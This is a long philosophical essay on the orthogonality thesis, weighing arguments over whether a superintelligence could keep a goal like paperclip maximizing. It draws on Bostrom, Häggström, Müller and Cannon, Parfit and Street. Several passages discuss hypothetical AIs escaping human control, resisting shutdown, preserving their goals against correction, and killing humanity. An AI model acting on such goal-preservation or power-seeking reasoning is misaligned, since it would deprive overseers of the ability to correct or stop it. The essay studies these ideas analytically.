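Imagining something may not show that it is possible. A commenter on Arbital compares the thesis to the claim that some whole number must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many whole numbers. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one (for 12, it is 2 × 2 × 3). Someone who hadn't seen the proof could easily imagine an enormous number with two, because they would be imagining its size and not its factors. Similarly, a person who pictures a paperclip maximizer may be picturing a clever robot beside a heap of paperclips, without the thinking that is supposed to connect them.

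Arbital answers that defenders give a construction that people can check, and that no similar construction exists for absurdities such as a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5. If the steelworks planner believed this, it would get its sums wrong and its forecasts would suffer. Switching its goal from lives to paperclips leaves the forecasts unchanged. Many known agent designs let the builder choose the goal, but none lets the builder choose what 2 + 2 equals and still produces an otherwise effective agent.

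This is a good answer for the steelworks planner, which anyone can run with a pencil. For a superintelligence, the construction includes the step "forecast the results of every action accurately", which the reader still has to imagine someone carrying out. But that step doesn't mention paperclips, so someone who thinks it is impossible has a reason to doubt superintelligence with any goal, including a kind one. To rule out the paperclip maximizer in particular, they need to explain why good forecasts would be available for saving lives but not for making paperclips.

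### "Rational beings" and "superefficient algorithms"

Armstrong notices that the wording of the convergence claim affects how plausible it sounds. "All human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds reasonable to him, while "all human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" seems ridiculous. Yet he uses "intelligent agent" and "superefficient algorithm" for the same systems. He also quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

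The word "being" suggests a person, who might listen to reason, and "algorithm" suggests a mere machine. Yudkowsky and Soares call these two habits of thought anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism, and here changing one noun is enough to switch between them. If an intuition about what goals a system could have depends on what people call it, the intuition is weak evidence about the system.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Armstrong changes more than the noun. A baker and a surgeon can follow the same morality and carry out different tasks, so someone could consistently accept his first sentence and reject his second. A better test would be "all human-designed superefficient algorithms would follow the same morality". That also sounds odd, which suggests that the noun accounts for some of the difference, but an experiment that changed only the noun would be better evidence than how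 the sentences sound to any one reader. The chess joke has a different weakness. A chess program can't represent hungry people, so we can infer little from its indifference to them about a general intelligence that can.

Defenders of orthogonality should be as careful with the word "algorithm" as their critics are with "rational being". Armstrong opens his case against convergence with the ridiculous-sounding sentence, but the Oracle argument doesn't depend on it. Connecting an Oracle to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would have the same result whatever people called the combination.

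## The superintelligence that could question its own goal

Armstrong's case against convergence leaves open the possibility that reflection would lead very intelligent minds to give up goals like making paperclips. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine clever enough to escape human control would also be clever enough to ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

Their target is a common argument that AI threatens human survival, which they reconstruct in three steps:

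1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People accept the first premise, that we would lose control of a superintelligence, because they imagine something with all their own abilities and more, which is general intelligence. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, is true of instrumental intelligence. The argument then has the same fault as "rivers have banks, and banks lend money, so rivers have something that lends money". Treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't fix the argument, because the thesis would hold only for that part.

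### Stepping outside the game

Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence is enough to escape human control. If it were, the argument would work. A chess program can play far better than any human and still have no information about anything beyond the board. They discuss AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's imagined chess computer, which works out that it would win more games if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off. In their version, it might conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to win.

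To reach that conclusion, the computer has to consider the world beyond chess moves. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to move between narrower and wider "frames" as a feature of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child uses this ability when deciding that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and so lets the child win.

Müller and Cannon also imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. In the usual story, this machine can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They call this limit arbitrary and ask why a machine that can realize its power supply is relevant can't also realize that the value of its goal is relevant.

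Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine could consider every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, but that intelligence also involves rejecting false thoughts, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the thought that something is more important than winning is false, and a more intelligent machine will be less likely to believe it. This answer assumes that the machine understands "important" in terms of its own goal, which a believer in objective values would dispute.

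A simpler reason to think the line isn't arbitrary is that the power supply affects how many games the machine wins, but the value of winning doesn't. One of Müller and Cannon's examples illustrates this. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to a general who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general still wants to win the war, so this flexibility serves a fixed goal. A general who wondered whether the war was just would better illustrate what they have in mind.

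### Four ways to keep a strange goal

Müller and Cannon consider four ways in which a generally intelligent agent might go on pursuing a goal like making paperclips:

1. It is unable to reflect on its goals.
2. It could reflect on them but doesn't.
3. It reflects on them but never revises them.
4. It revises them but doesn't act on the new ones.

They reject all four because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. They conclude that anyone who thinks the orthogonality thesis holds for general intelligence needs substantial new arguments.

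Humans show that an intelligent agent can revise its goals. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that an intelligent agent with a strange goal is possible. Müller and Cannon can still ask what would stop a superintelligence from revising its goals as humans do.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do whatever humans can. He also rejects the idea that it might revise its goals without acting on the new ones, because he defines an AI's goals as whatever it acts to achieve. Under this definition, a machine that decided paperclips were worthless but kept making them would not have revised its goal.

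He is less sure how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal. People do so more than other animals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more, but he calls this extrapolating wildly and thinks the answer may depend on the design. His main reply is that reflection would rarely lead to revision. To decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips, the machine needs some standard of "better". It still has its old goal at that point, so it would judge each option by how many paperclips would result.

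Dung gives much the same reply and adds that critics have misread the thesis, which allows for a superintelligence that reasons about morality better than any human. Such a machine could write excellent ethics papers and could change its own goal. But it would usually have no motive to change its goal, because the new goal would not help it achieve the old one.

### Goal-content integrity

Bostrom calls the mechanism behind this reply "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent the goal from changing. It can still drop an instrumental goal when it finds a better way to achieve its final one. For example, a sand-counter would stop building boats if it found that drones did the job better.

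Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine can make 1,000 paperclips a day for 100 days, and is considering whether to switch to preserving ecosystems after the first day. It compares

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{now}}\mid\text{keep}]=100{,}000\quad\text{with}\quad\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{now}}\mid\text{switch}]=1{,}000$$

𝔼 means the expected value, and U_now is the machine's utility under its present goal, which is the number of paperclips. The machine uses U_now to judge both options because it doesn't yet have any other goal. The forests it would save don't affect the comparison, however well it understands them. Dung gives the example of a football player who wants their team to win. If the player's goal changed, they might join the opposing team, so the change would be bad by the standard of their present goal.

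Bostrom allows for several exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they trust it in a deal. It might change its goals to please or frustrate other agents who care what those goals are. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. And it might discard part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is worth.

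Häggström describes an extreme case in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximizer gives up its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that this may not work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial theory of rational choice developed partly to help agents resist such blackmail.

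Most of these exceptions don't involve discovering that a goal is worthless. The closest is a final goal about one's own goals, but an agent must already have that goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was better and switch. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal" all along, rather than simply to maximize paperclips.

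Häggström later admits that this reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending. The reply would also let a defender explain away any evidence that a machine had revised its final goal. If a machine made paperclips for a year, thought about it and stopped, the defender could say that making paperclips hadn't been its final goal. To avoid this, people would need a way to identify a machine's final goal before it had the chance to reflect.

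### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she doesn't press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal before the second. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, but doesn't press the button. She stops painting on the second day, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall, so she is not failing to pursue any goal she has.

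A critic in the online discussion of the paper replies that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows that it won't be unless she keeps the goal. This seems right if her goal is about how the wall ends up. Another participant suggests two ways in which an agent could add up the value of the future:

$$\sum_t V_{\text{now}}(s_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

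Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, V_now is how much the agent values that state under its present goal, and V_t is how much it will value that state under the goal it has at time t. An agent that maximizes the sum on the left has a reason to protect its goal. An agent that maximizes the sum on the right has a reason to change its goal to one that is very easy to satisfy, such as leaving everything as it is. It would stop making paperclips because the new goal is easier to satisfy, not because it had found something more worthwhile to do.

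Southan grants in the discussion that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational, and claims only that abandoning one isn't irrational. The paper doesn't predict that machines will change their goals, but it weakens the idea that rationality alone would make a paperclip maximizer protect its goal. To have a reason to protect it, the machine must also care now about future paperclips, as people usually imagine it does.

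### The moral realist argument

Häggström and Dung both assume that the machine judges a new goal by its old one. Moral realists, who believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or wants, can object that a machine could discover that its goal is worthless just as it discovers any other fact.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a blog post, uses this idea to argue against the thesis. The argument has three steps:

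1. There are objective truths about what is worth pursuing.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. It would then be moved to pursue what is worth pursuing, and would give up paperclips.

The blogger defends the discovery step by comparing morality to mathematics and logic. A machine capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus, and would know that no bachelor is married. We learn such things by reasoning rather than observation. If a machine can reason its way to them, the blogger thinks, it can reason its way to moral truths too. People can imagine a genius who rejects evolution but is excellent at everything else, but they would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution.

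A commenter answers with an example from geometry. Mathematicians long took Euclid's postulate about parallel lines for granted, then found that geometries without it were equally consistent. Similarly, a mind that didn't assume happiness is good might work out a consistent morality that most humans would find evil. A realist can reply that a consistent morality can still be false, and that only one of these moralities is correct. But the machine would then need a way to tell which one, and the comparison with mathematics doesn't provide it.

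Mathematical and moral truths also differ in how useful they are to a paperclip maximizer. Like the steelworks planner, it needs correct mathematics to make good forecasts. It also needs to know what people believe about morality to predict what they will do. But it can predict their actions just as well without knowing whether those beliefs are true, so it may have little reason to find out.

The blogger thinks there is an 85% chance that moral realism is true and roughly a 50% chance that the orthogonality thesis is. If the argument above were the only reason to reject the thesis, the other two steps would need a joint probability of about 59% (0.5/0.85), given that realism is true.

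*Against Coercion* (2026) makes the similar but more cautious claim that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about moral values. A future AI would adopt these values whether or not its designers wanted it to, but only if it was a genuine moral agent. The paper notes that moral laws, unlike physical ones, can be broken. So a machine could presumably know a moral law and still break it.

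### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

The realist argument works only if moral competence leads to moral motivation, and the nine experiments separated the two. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, because action also requires a desire. If you believe the tide is coming in, you will move your towel only if you want it to stay dry. On this view, a machine could be certain that making paperclips was wrong and still have no desire to stop.

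If Hume is right, a machine can know its goal is worthless and keep pursuing it without making any mistake in its reasoning. Some philosophers go further and hold that practical rationality consists only of taking suitable means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes that this appears to threaten the idea that reason requires people to be moral. Müller and Cannon contrast Hume with Immanuel Kant, who held that more rational beings would understand morality better and be more motivated to follow it.

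Motivational internalism would support the third step of the argument. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines it as the view that a sincere moral judgement is necessarily linked to at least a minimal motivation to act on it. Externalists deny any necessary link. Someone can accept both internalism and Hume's view by holding that moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs. But in the realist argument, moral judgements are beliefs about objective truths, so the argument depends on a form of internalism that Hume would reject.

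Bostrom points out that even if beliefs can motivate an agent, it might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation. A paperclip maximizer could feel a slight reluctance to kill people and kill them anyway. The blogger replies that people overcome strong instincts by thinking about them, and that developers train AIs rather than programming desires into them directly. But training can also produce strong desires, and people often fail to overcome strong urges, such as the urge to smoke.

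Dung raises a different problem, that of amoralists, who understand morality very well in theory but don't care about it. An amoralist might be an ethics professor who gives good advice but never feels any pull to follow it. Internalists generally accept that such people could exist. They deny only that amoralists sincerely judge anything to be wrong, and say, for instance, that amoralists use the word "wrong" without fully meaning it. So if a superintelligence announced that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says is not comforting.

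This leaves the realist with a dilemma. If knowing that something is wrong only means getting the facts right, intelligence may well guarantee that knowledge, but the knowledge may not motivate. If knowing also includes being motivated to avoid it, intelligence may not guarantee the knowledge. A realist could insist that a mind without genuine moral judgement is missing an important truth, so it isn't fully intelligent. Bostrom replies that such a mind could still have superb instrumental intelligence.

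Dung also cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower. Anyone who relies on the combination is therefore relying on a minority view even among specialists, though this doesn't show that the view is false.

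The argument depends on three claims: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but doesn't rule it out, and admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his case against Müller and Cannon.

Even then, the machine's new goal might seem as monstrous as the old one. Bostrom has considered the possibility that morality truly requires maximizing pleasure. In Häggström's description, a superintelligence that discovered this would have reason to convert all the matter it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement for this, so it would kill everyone. Müller and Cannon accept that a superintelligence might conclude that human extinction would be best, though they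 don't endorse that conclusion and say that extinction might not involve harming anyone.

### What human reflection is evidence of

Müller and Cannon treat human reflection as evidence of what general intelligence includes, because humans are the only clear example available and they question their goals. Defenders of orthogonality can reply that the calibration argument applies to exactly this inference. A commenter on the blog post similarly objects that the only minds of human-level intelligence anyone could ask about morality are human.

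The warning about human examples applies to both defenders and critics of the idea that intelligence and goals are independent. Häggström compares a paperclip maximizer to a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to buy heroin, and the amoralist is also a human example. A single clever person who knows what is right and doesn't care would be enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral motivation, while critics couldn't prove the opposite with any number of thoughtful people. But that person would still have ordinary human drives, so we could infer little from the example about a mind with only one goal.

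Bostrom suggests that people often don't know exactly what their final goals are, so what looks like a new goal may be a discovery about an old one. He accepts that some changes are real. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake. But they may already want to become a person who loves someone in that way. Häggström goes further and attributes the flexibility of human goals to confusion, which a machine with a clear view of its own goal wouldn't share.

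Dung proposes that humans' final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise either. This preserves the comparison between humans and machines, but it implies that people care about justice or their children only as a means to satisfying such drives, which is hard to believe. His other suggestion, that intelligence and goals could be independent in machines even if they aren't in humans, is more plausible. But it means that human psychology can't be used to support the thesis.

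Müller and Cannon themselves mention that people often reconsider a goal for another reason, which is that it conflicts with a second goal. A father who works every weekend may cut back because he also wants to know his children. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no second goal that could conflict with the first. Heylighen thinks that truly intelligent agents would not be like this, because they would need many values and have to compromise between them. If he is right, machines may revise their goals much as people do. But they would still be weighing one of their own values against another, and if none of those values concerned human welfare, reflection might not add one that did.

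### What would decide it

Whether a paperclip maximizer could outwit everyone depends on its abilities, so defining general intelligence to include revising bad goals would not settle the question. Müller and Cannon accept that an instrumentally intelligent machine could do great damage, but they doubt that it could understand people well enough to take control without also being able to reflect on its goals. Häggström and Dung grant that the machine could reflect on its goal but deny that doing so would change it.

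The sides differ most clearly over which goal a capable mind will have after reflection. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. If the orthogonality thesis is true, it could settle almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, it will always settle on the goal that morality prescribes. There might also be only a limited number of goals it could settle on, in which case the machine's initial goal would help determine which one.

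In principle, researchers could test this by giving equally capable machines very different goals, letting them reflect for a long time, and comparing the results. If the machines kept their original goals, or changed them in unrelated ways, that would support Häggström and Dung. If they all moved towards the same goal, and more capable machines did so more reliably, that would support the realists. But the researchers would have to rule out that the machines had learned to prefer that goal in training, or were changing their goals to please the testers.

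Human history can't replace this experiment, because the people who have come to reject cruelty after thinking about it all started with human feelings, including some sympathy for others. Many see this change of mind as progress towards a moral truth, but those feelings might have led people to the same conclusion even if no such truth existed.

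## The man indifferent to future Tuesdays: strange goals and rationality

Many people would call a superintelligence irrational if it thought carefully about its goal and went on making paperclips. But philosophers disagree about whether a goal can be irrational when the agent has its facts right and plans well. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued that it can, using an imaginary man as an example.

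The man is a hedonist who cares equally about the pleasure and pain in every part of his future except Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone does, but he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would therefore choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday.

Parfit rules out the mistakes that might explain this choice. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that the days of the week are only a convention. He simply has this pattern of concern, and isn't doing penance or trying to toughen himself up.

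### Why Parfit calls the preference irrational

Hume's followers hold that a desire can't be irrational unless it involves some mistake in belief, and the man has made none. Parfit disagrees, writing, "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational." He argues that people have reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that a desire is open to criticism if nothing about its object gives anyone a reason to want it. The day of the week makes no difference to how pain feels, so it is no reason to choose the worse pain.

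Parfit doesn't think a desire is irrational just because it is odd. Many people hate the squeak of chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks, and he sees nothing wrong with that. He also approves of the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon simply because they like the idea. His clearest examples of irrational concern involve an arbitrary line in time or space. He imagines a man who gives generously to flood victims less than a mile from his home but won't help those a mile and a quarter away.

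Parfit answers the possible objection that the Tuesday case is too bizarre to judge by calling it a cruder version of something common, caring less about pain that is further off. He imagines another man who cares fully about the next 12 months and half as much about everything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. The comparison makes indifference to Tuesdays seem less remote only because it makes the man who has it seem more like an ordinary human.

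Of two machines Bostrom imagines, only one fails Parfit's test. A machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay and ignores the neighbouring island of Panay draws an arbitrary line, like the man who helps only people within a mile. A paperclip maximizer that values every paperclip equally, wherever and whenever it exists, does not. To criticize the paperclip maximizer, Parfit would need his broader claim that it is irrational to want something in no respect worth wanting. That claim is harder to apply, since a machine might "just like the idea" of paperclips, as Nagel's character likes the idea of parsley on the moon.

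Richard Yetter Chappell (2021) explains in *Parfit's Ethics* why Parfit needs the broader claim. The man could remove his arbitrary line by becoming indifferent to future agony on every day of the week. He would then be consistent, but Chappell thinks he would be even more irrational, because he would ignore how bad agony is on seven days instead of one.

Subjectivists, who think that all reasons for acting come from what people want, have trouble agreeing with this. If the man doesn't care about future agony, they seem forced to say that he has no reason to avoid it. David Sobel suggested that subjectivists could hold that anyone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring it about. The man will want the pain to stop when Tuesday comes, so he has a reason on Monday to prevent it. Chappell replies that subjectivists would still have to treat a desire to count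 blades of grass as no less important than an equally strong desire to avoid agony.

### Street's visitor from another planet

Sharon Street, a philosopher who rejects Parfit's view of reasons, defended the man in her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". She thinks he seems less obviously irrational once people imagine a coherent version of him in detail. Most readers probably picture an ordinary person with one peculiar preference, and an ordinary person who claimed to have that preference would probably be confused. Chappell summarizes and criticizes her argument in a 2009 blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*.

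Street distinguishes two ways to understand the case. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he bitterly regrets the booking. This reading fits Parfit's wording best, but it means that from Wednesday to Monday he has to plot to stop his Tuesday self from cancelling. It is almost as if a different person takes over his body every Tuesday. Booking the operation then looks more like cruelty to somebody else than like bad planning.

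Alternatively, the man might remain indifferent to the pain when Tuesday comes. Street calls this version of him Indy. Because of some strange evolutionary history, Indy regularly stops minding pain on Tuesdays, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while walking on hot coals. He still feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the usual way, so having an operation on a Tuesday seems quite sensible for him. In a passage quoted in Hopster's *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (2017), Street writes that a coherent character of this sort, accurately imagined, would resemble "an interesting visitor from another planet" more than a human being.

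### Chappell's version of the man

Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one day that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. His preference may therefore depend on a change in how he experiences pain, which happens to occur on Tuesdays. To test whether caring about the day itself is irrational, we need to keep the pain the same and change only the day.

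So Chappell proposes a third version. This man has the same psychology all week, and his preference is explicitly about Tuesdays. If he mistakenly believes on a Tuesday that it is Wednesday, pain is as agonizing for him as on any other day. Chappell then offers a choice between two sessions in an experience machine, an imaginary device that can give someone any experience:

- On Tuesday, the machine makes him suffer intensely while convincing him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
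- On Wednesday, the machine makes him suffer moderately.

A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the Tuesday session, but then he no longer seems reasonable. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is only trying to suffer less, as most people would, and he was never indifferent to Tuesdays. Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays seems as irrational as ever.

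This shows that Indy can't vindicate the preference that Parfit criticized. It is a weaker reply to Street's suspicion about how readers imagine such cases, because Chappell's man is hard to imagine too. He knows exactly what agony is like and dreads it when it is scheduled for any other day, yet feels nothing when he reads "Tuesday" on the appointment card. Readers who can't imagine this may go back to picturing a human who has failed to understand something. One commenter on Chappell's post agreed that this version seemed irrational, but admitted to filling in details that the story left open. Parfit could answer that no added detail would make the name of a day a reason to choose agony.

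### Caligula, the grass-counter and the hand-clasper

Indy is one of several imaginary characters whom philosophers call "ideally coherent eccentrics". Their values are bizarre but fit together perfectly and don't depend on any factual mistake. One of these characters, the philosopher Allan Gibbard's Caligula, is named after the Roman emperor and wants to torture people for fun. Street also mentions characters who value counting blades of grass or clasping their hands.

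On Street's view, what people have reason to do depends on what follows from all their values and the facts. Hopster illustrates this with Laura, who orders bluefin tuna without knowing that the species is endangered. If she cares about endangered species, she has a reason not to order it, whether or not she realizes it. The ideally coherent Caligula hasn't overlooked anything, so Street's view implies that he is right to think he has a reason to torture people.

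Many philosophers think this is a good reason to reject the view. Hopster, who defends a version of it, replies that the real Caligula had a reputation for killing on a whim and was probably mistaken by his own standards. The imaginary Caligula knows how much torture hurts, expects other people to punish him, and has thought of many other ways to have fun, but still prefers torture. Hopster thinks he would be so different from anyone we know that our intuitions about his reasons may not be reliable.

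Hopster also cites a 2011 study by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, which found that people treat moral judgements as binding on members of their own culture but become more relativist about aliens and people with very different ways of life. This suggests that many people wouldn't insist that an alien Caligula was mistaken, though Hopster notes that nobody had yet asked people about ideally coherent eccentrics.

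Street uses these characters against moral realists. There are countless coherent sets of values, and realists think one or a few of them are correct. She compares a realist who thinks humans have roughly the right values to someone who insists they have won the New York Lottery when their only evidence is that they bought a ticket.

Chappell answers that this comparison only works if every coherent set of values is equally likely to be correct. We give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how the draw works, but no random draw decided whether pain is bad. Someone who is 99% confident that agony is bad doesn't have to become less confident whenever a philosopher thinks of another coherent set of values on which agony is good.

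A coherent Caligula could defend his own values in the same way. Chappell accepts that his view has the same form as views he considers badly wrong, and says those views are wrong because of the values they contain. This position is consistent, but it gives Caligula no reason to change his mind.

Chappell and Street both find it plausible that very different sets of values could be perfectly coherent, and this agreement matters more for the orthogonality thesis than their disagreement does. Chappell thinks Caligula would be wrong, but not that Caligula's values must contain a contradiction.

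### Irrational but not unintelligent

Bostrom mentions Parfit's man when he presents the orthogonality thesis. He takes no position on whether the man is irrational, and says only that the man isn't necessarily unintelligent. The man could be excellent at prediction and planning even if he isn't sensitive to what Parfit would call objective reasons. Bostrom framed the thesis in terms of intelligence because some philosophers take "rationality" to include more than skill at prediction and planning. He wanted to know what powerful systems would do, and a system can be very powerful even if philosophers wouldn't call it rational.

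Bostrom says that the man could have "impeccable instrumental rationality", but that may be too generous to the man Parfit describes. Suppose that on Sunday he pays £10 to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he minds that day's pain, so he pays another £10 to move the operation back to Wednesday, and has spent £20 without changing the date. A good planner would foresee this on Sunday and either keep the money or insist on a booking he couldn't cancel. So intelligence would help him deal with his changing preferences, but it wouldn't necessarily make him care about future Tuesdays. The man in Chappell's version avoids this problem because his preferences don't change.

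Irrationality is harder to separate from lack of intelligence if intelligence includes judging which differences matter. A good doctor knows that a patient's allergies matter when choosing a drug and that the patient's star sign doesn't. Someone who thinks the day of the week matters when choosing between two pains may seem to be making the same sort of mistake as a doctor who consults horoscopes.

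But the doctor's mistake is about what the drug will do, and the man makes no mistake about what the operation will do. We can write his choice as

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}[\text{pain}_t\mid a]$$

Here 𝔼[pain_t | a] is how much pain he expects on day t if he chooses action a, and w_t is how much he cares about pain on that day. Suppose the operation would cause 90 units of pain on Tuesday or 5 on Wednesday. Most people give every day a weight of 1, so they compare 90 with 5 and choose Wednesday. The man forecasts the same amounts of pain but gives future Tuesdays a weight of 0, so he compares 0 with 5 and chooses Tuesday.

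Imagine a hospital hires him to schedule other people's operations. He would put them all on Wednesday, because he knows that his patients care about Tuesdays. He could explain why the alternative would horrify them. He can therefore judge which differences matter to other people, and would do the job as well as anyone else with the same forecasts.

We could still define intelligence to include giving one's own future Tuesdays the right weight, which would make the man less intelligent by definition. But this definition wouldn't change how well he schedules operations or which day he books for himself.

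A critic of the thesis could claim, without relying on definitions, that a mind good at spotting irrelevant differences in its forecasts would also stop caring about them. Some people seem to work this way, and may start giving money to flood victims once they realize they had ignored them only because the victims lived slightly too far away. Heylighen might expect a link like this in evolved creatures, whose needs shape what they learn. Evolution would also tend to remove indifference to future Tuesdays, because animals that never prepared for danger on one day in seven would probably leave fewer descendants. That could explain why nobody has met a creature with this indifference, but it doesn't rule it out in a machine with a different origin.

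Parfit's case can't show whether enough intelligence would make a mind rational in his sense. Parfit stipulates that the man knows Tuesday is an arbitrary label and still doesn't care, and a stipulation isn't evidence about how real minds develop. Arguing that a superintelligence would lose the indifference because the indifference is irrational doesn't help either, since it assumes that intelligence brings this kind of rationality, which is what the critic needs to show.

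### Reasons and predictions

Street's defence of the man resembles the calibration argument. According to both, people's reactions to a strange mind become less reliable the less human it is. Hopster comes closest to stating the calibration argument when he doubts intuitions about creatures radically different from familiar agents.

But Street is writing about what the man has reason to do, while the calibration argument is about which minds could exist and how they would behave. Someone can call the man irrational and still confidently predict that he will book the operation for Tuesday, whereas the intuition that a strange goal doesn't fit an intelligent mind usually includes a prediction that the goal won't last.

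The two arguments can therefore succeed or fail separately. If Street is right, a coherent sand-counter may have good reason to count sand, but engineers might still be unable to build one that stayed interested in it. If Parfit and Chappell are right, the sand-counter has no good reason to count sand, but it might still do so for a million years.

We have met only humans and animals, which is also a bigger problem for predictions about artificial minds than for Parfit's judgement. His claim that agony is as bad on Tuesday as on Wednesday rests on how agony feels, and meeting aliens who disagreed wouldn't change that.

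## The saucer of mud: whether some goals can be attributed to any mind

Parfit, Street and Chappell disagree about whether the man who ignores future Tuesdays is rational, but they all assume he has this strange preference. Other philosophers would object to that assumption, because they think a supposed desire can have so little point that it isn't a desire, so no human or machine could have it. If wanting paperclips for their own sake has that little point, then the idea of a superintelligence that wants only paperclips is incoherent, like the idea of a married bachelor.

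The calibration argument doesn't apply to this objection. Someone who has only met British bachelors can still be sure that no bachelor in Peru is married, because that follows from what the word means. Similarly, if wanting something by definition requires seeing some good in it, then that is true of every mind, however few kinds we have met.

### Wanting mud and turning on radios

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. Asked what for, he says he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. According to Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, Anscombe thought that if we take him seriously, we can look for something he finds desirable about having the mud. Yao suggests he might want to pretend to be a witch. If we find nothing, we have to conclude that he is, in Anscombe's phrase, "a babbling loon".

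*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes Anscombe's condition that the man must see the mud "under the aspect of some good". The paper notes that he may be mistaken in thinking the mud has this good feature, but the feature must really be a form of good. Philosophers use the term "the guise of the good" for the general idea that people want things only because those things seem good to them in some way. This idea is controversial even for humans. Orsi explains in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good* that Williams thought it took an "extra step" to get from wanting something to thinking it good.

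Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, thinks Anscombe conflated two ways of failing to understand someone: not knowing what they want, and finding what they want strange. If a man in a restaurant says he wants a fish, he means that he wants to eat one, but if he is holding a rod on a riverbank, he means that he wants to catch one. We fill in the rest from what we know about people and fish. People have no usual purpose for a saucer of mud, so if a man says he wants one, we don't know what he is asking for. But if he says he wants someone to put a saucer of mud in his hands, we know exactly what he wants, and we think he is weird because we have understood him. The goal that as many paperclips as possible should exist is at least as clear as his.

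Warren Quinn's 1993 example is about behaviour rather than speech. Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off. He wouldn't do it to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add details to show that the behaviour is not a reflex. Their "radioman" enters a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives. Quinn thought such a state might explain why he turned on a radio but gave him no reason to do so.

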